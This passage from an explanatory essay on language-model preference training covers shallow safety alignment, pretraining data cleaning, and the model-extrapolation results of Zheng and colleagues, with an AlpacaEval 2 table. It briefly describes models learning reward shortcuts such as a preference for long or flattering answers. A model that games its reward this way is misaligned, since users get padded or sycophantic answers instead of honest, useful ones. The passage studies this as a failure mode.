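Safety training can also be shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyzes the gradients of supervised training and DPO and concludes that both may act mainly on the first few tokens of a response.

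Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, which they consider effective but expensive. Cleaner data would improve the behaviour a model returns to and make the reference policy a better target for shrinkage.

### Too short a distance or the wrong direction

The best evidence that some models are undertrained comes from moving them further without any more training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, take the weights before preference training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and compute

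θ₀ + (1 + α)(θ₁ − θ₀)

with α above zero. This is the formula for weight averaging with λ = 1 + α, so it continues past the trained model where averaging moves back from it. The result is roughly like training with a smaller β.

They expected this to work because preference training changes the weights very little. In Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, preference training with DPO moved the weights only about 1/28 as far as the earlier supervised training had, yet it nearly doubled the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, from 8.7% to 17.3%.

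The researchers stopped DPO after different shares of its usual 478 steps and then extrapolated. They chose α with a reward model and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Share of the training | Score after DPO | Chosen α | Score after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 8.0 | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 2.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 0.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 0.3 | 20.2% |

Every model improved, including the fully trained one. The method also improved twelve published models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, by up to 4.5 points. The developers could therefore have raised these models' scores on this benchmark by going further.

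But the highest score in the table came from a model that had completed only a fifth of its training. Zheng and colleagues think that the model moves in a good direction early in training and later learns shortcuts, especially a preference for length. When they raised the learning rate or added epochs on the same fifth of the data, the model improved less than with extrapolation, and extrapolating from the resulting model also helped less. The recovery from 16.6% to 20.2% in the last two rows doesn't fit this account well, though such differences may partly reflect chance.

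The account fits better with a test that used training data deliberately biased towards long answers. With a fifth of the training on randomly chosen data, extrapolation raised the average reward from 4.37 to 6.08, but with the biased data it raised the reward only from 5.05 to 5.11. With two fifths of the training on biased data, no extrapolation helped.

So the policy stopped at 20% seems to have learned useful values too weakly, which extrapolation could correct. Extrapolation can't correct for missing values in the same way, because it multiplies every change by the same factor. In the example with three values, stopping at t = 10 gave the fast value 100% of its fitted weight and the slow value 10%. An α of 2.5 would raise the slow value to only 35% and the fast one to 350%. If the fast value were a preference for long or flattering answers, the model would become much worse. When Zheng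 and colleagues set α too high, their models failed in a similar way and began to produce gibberish or answers that never ended.
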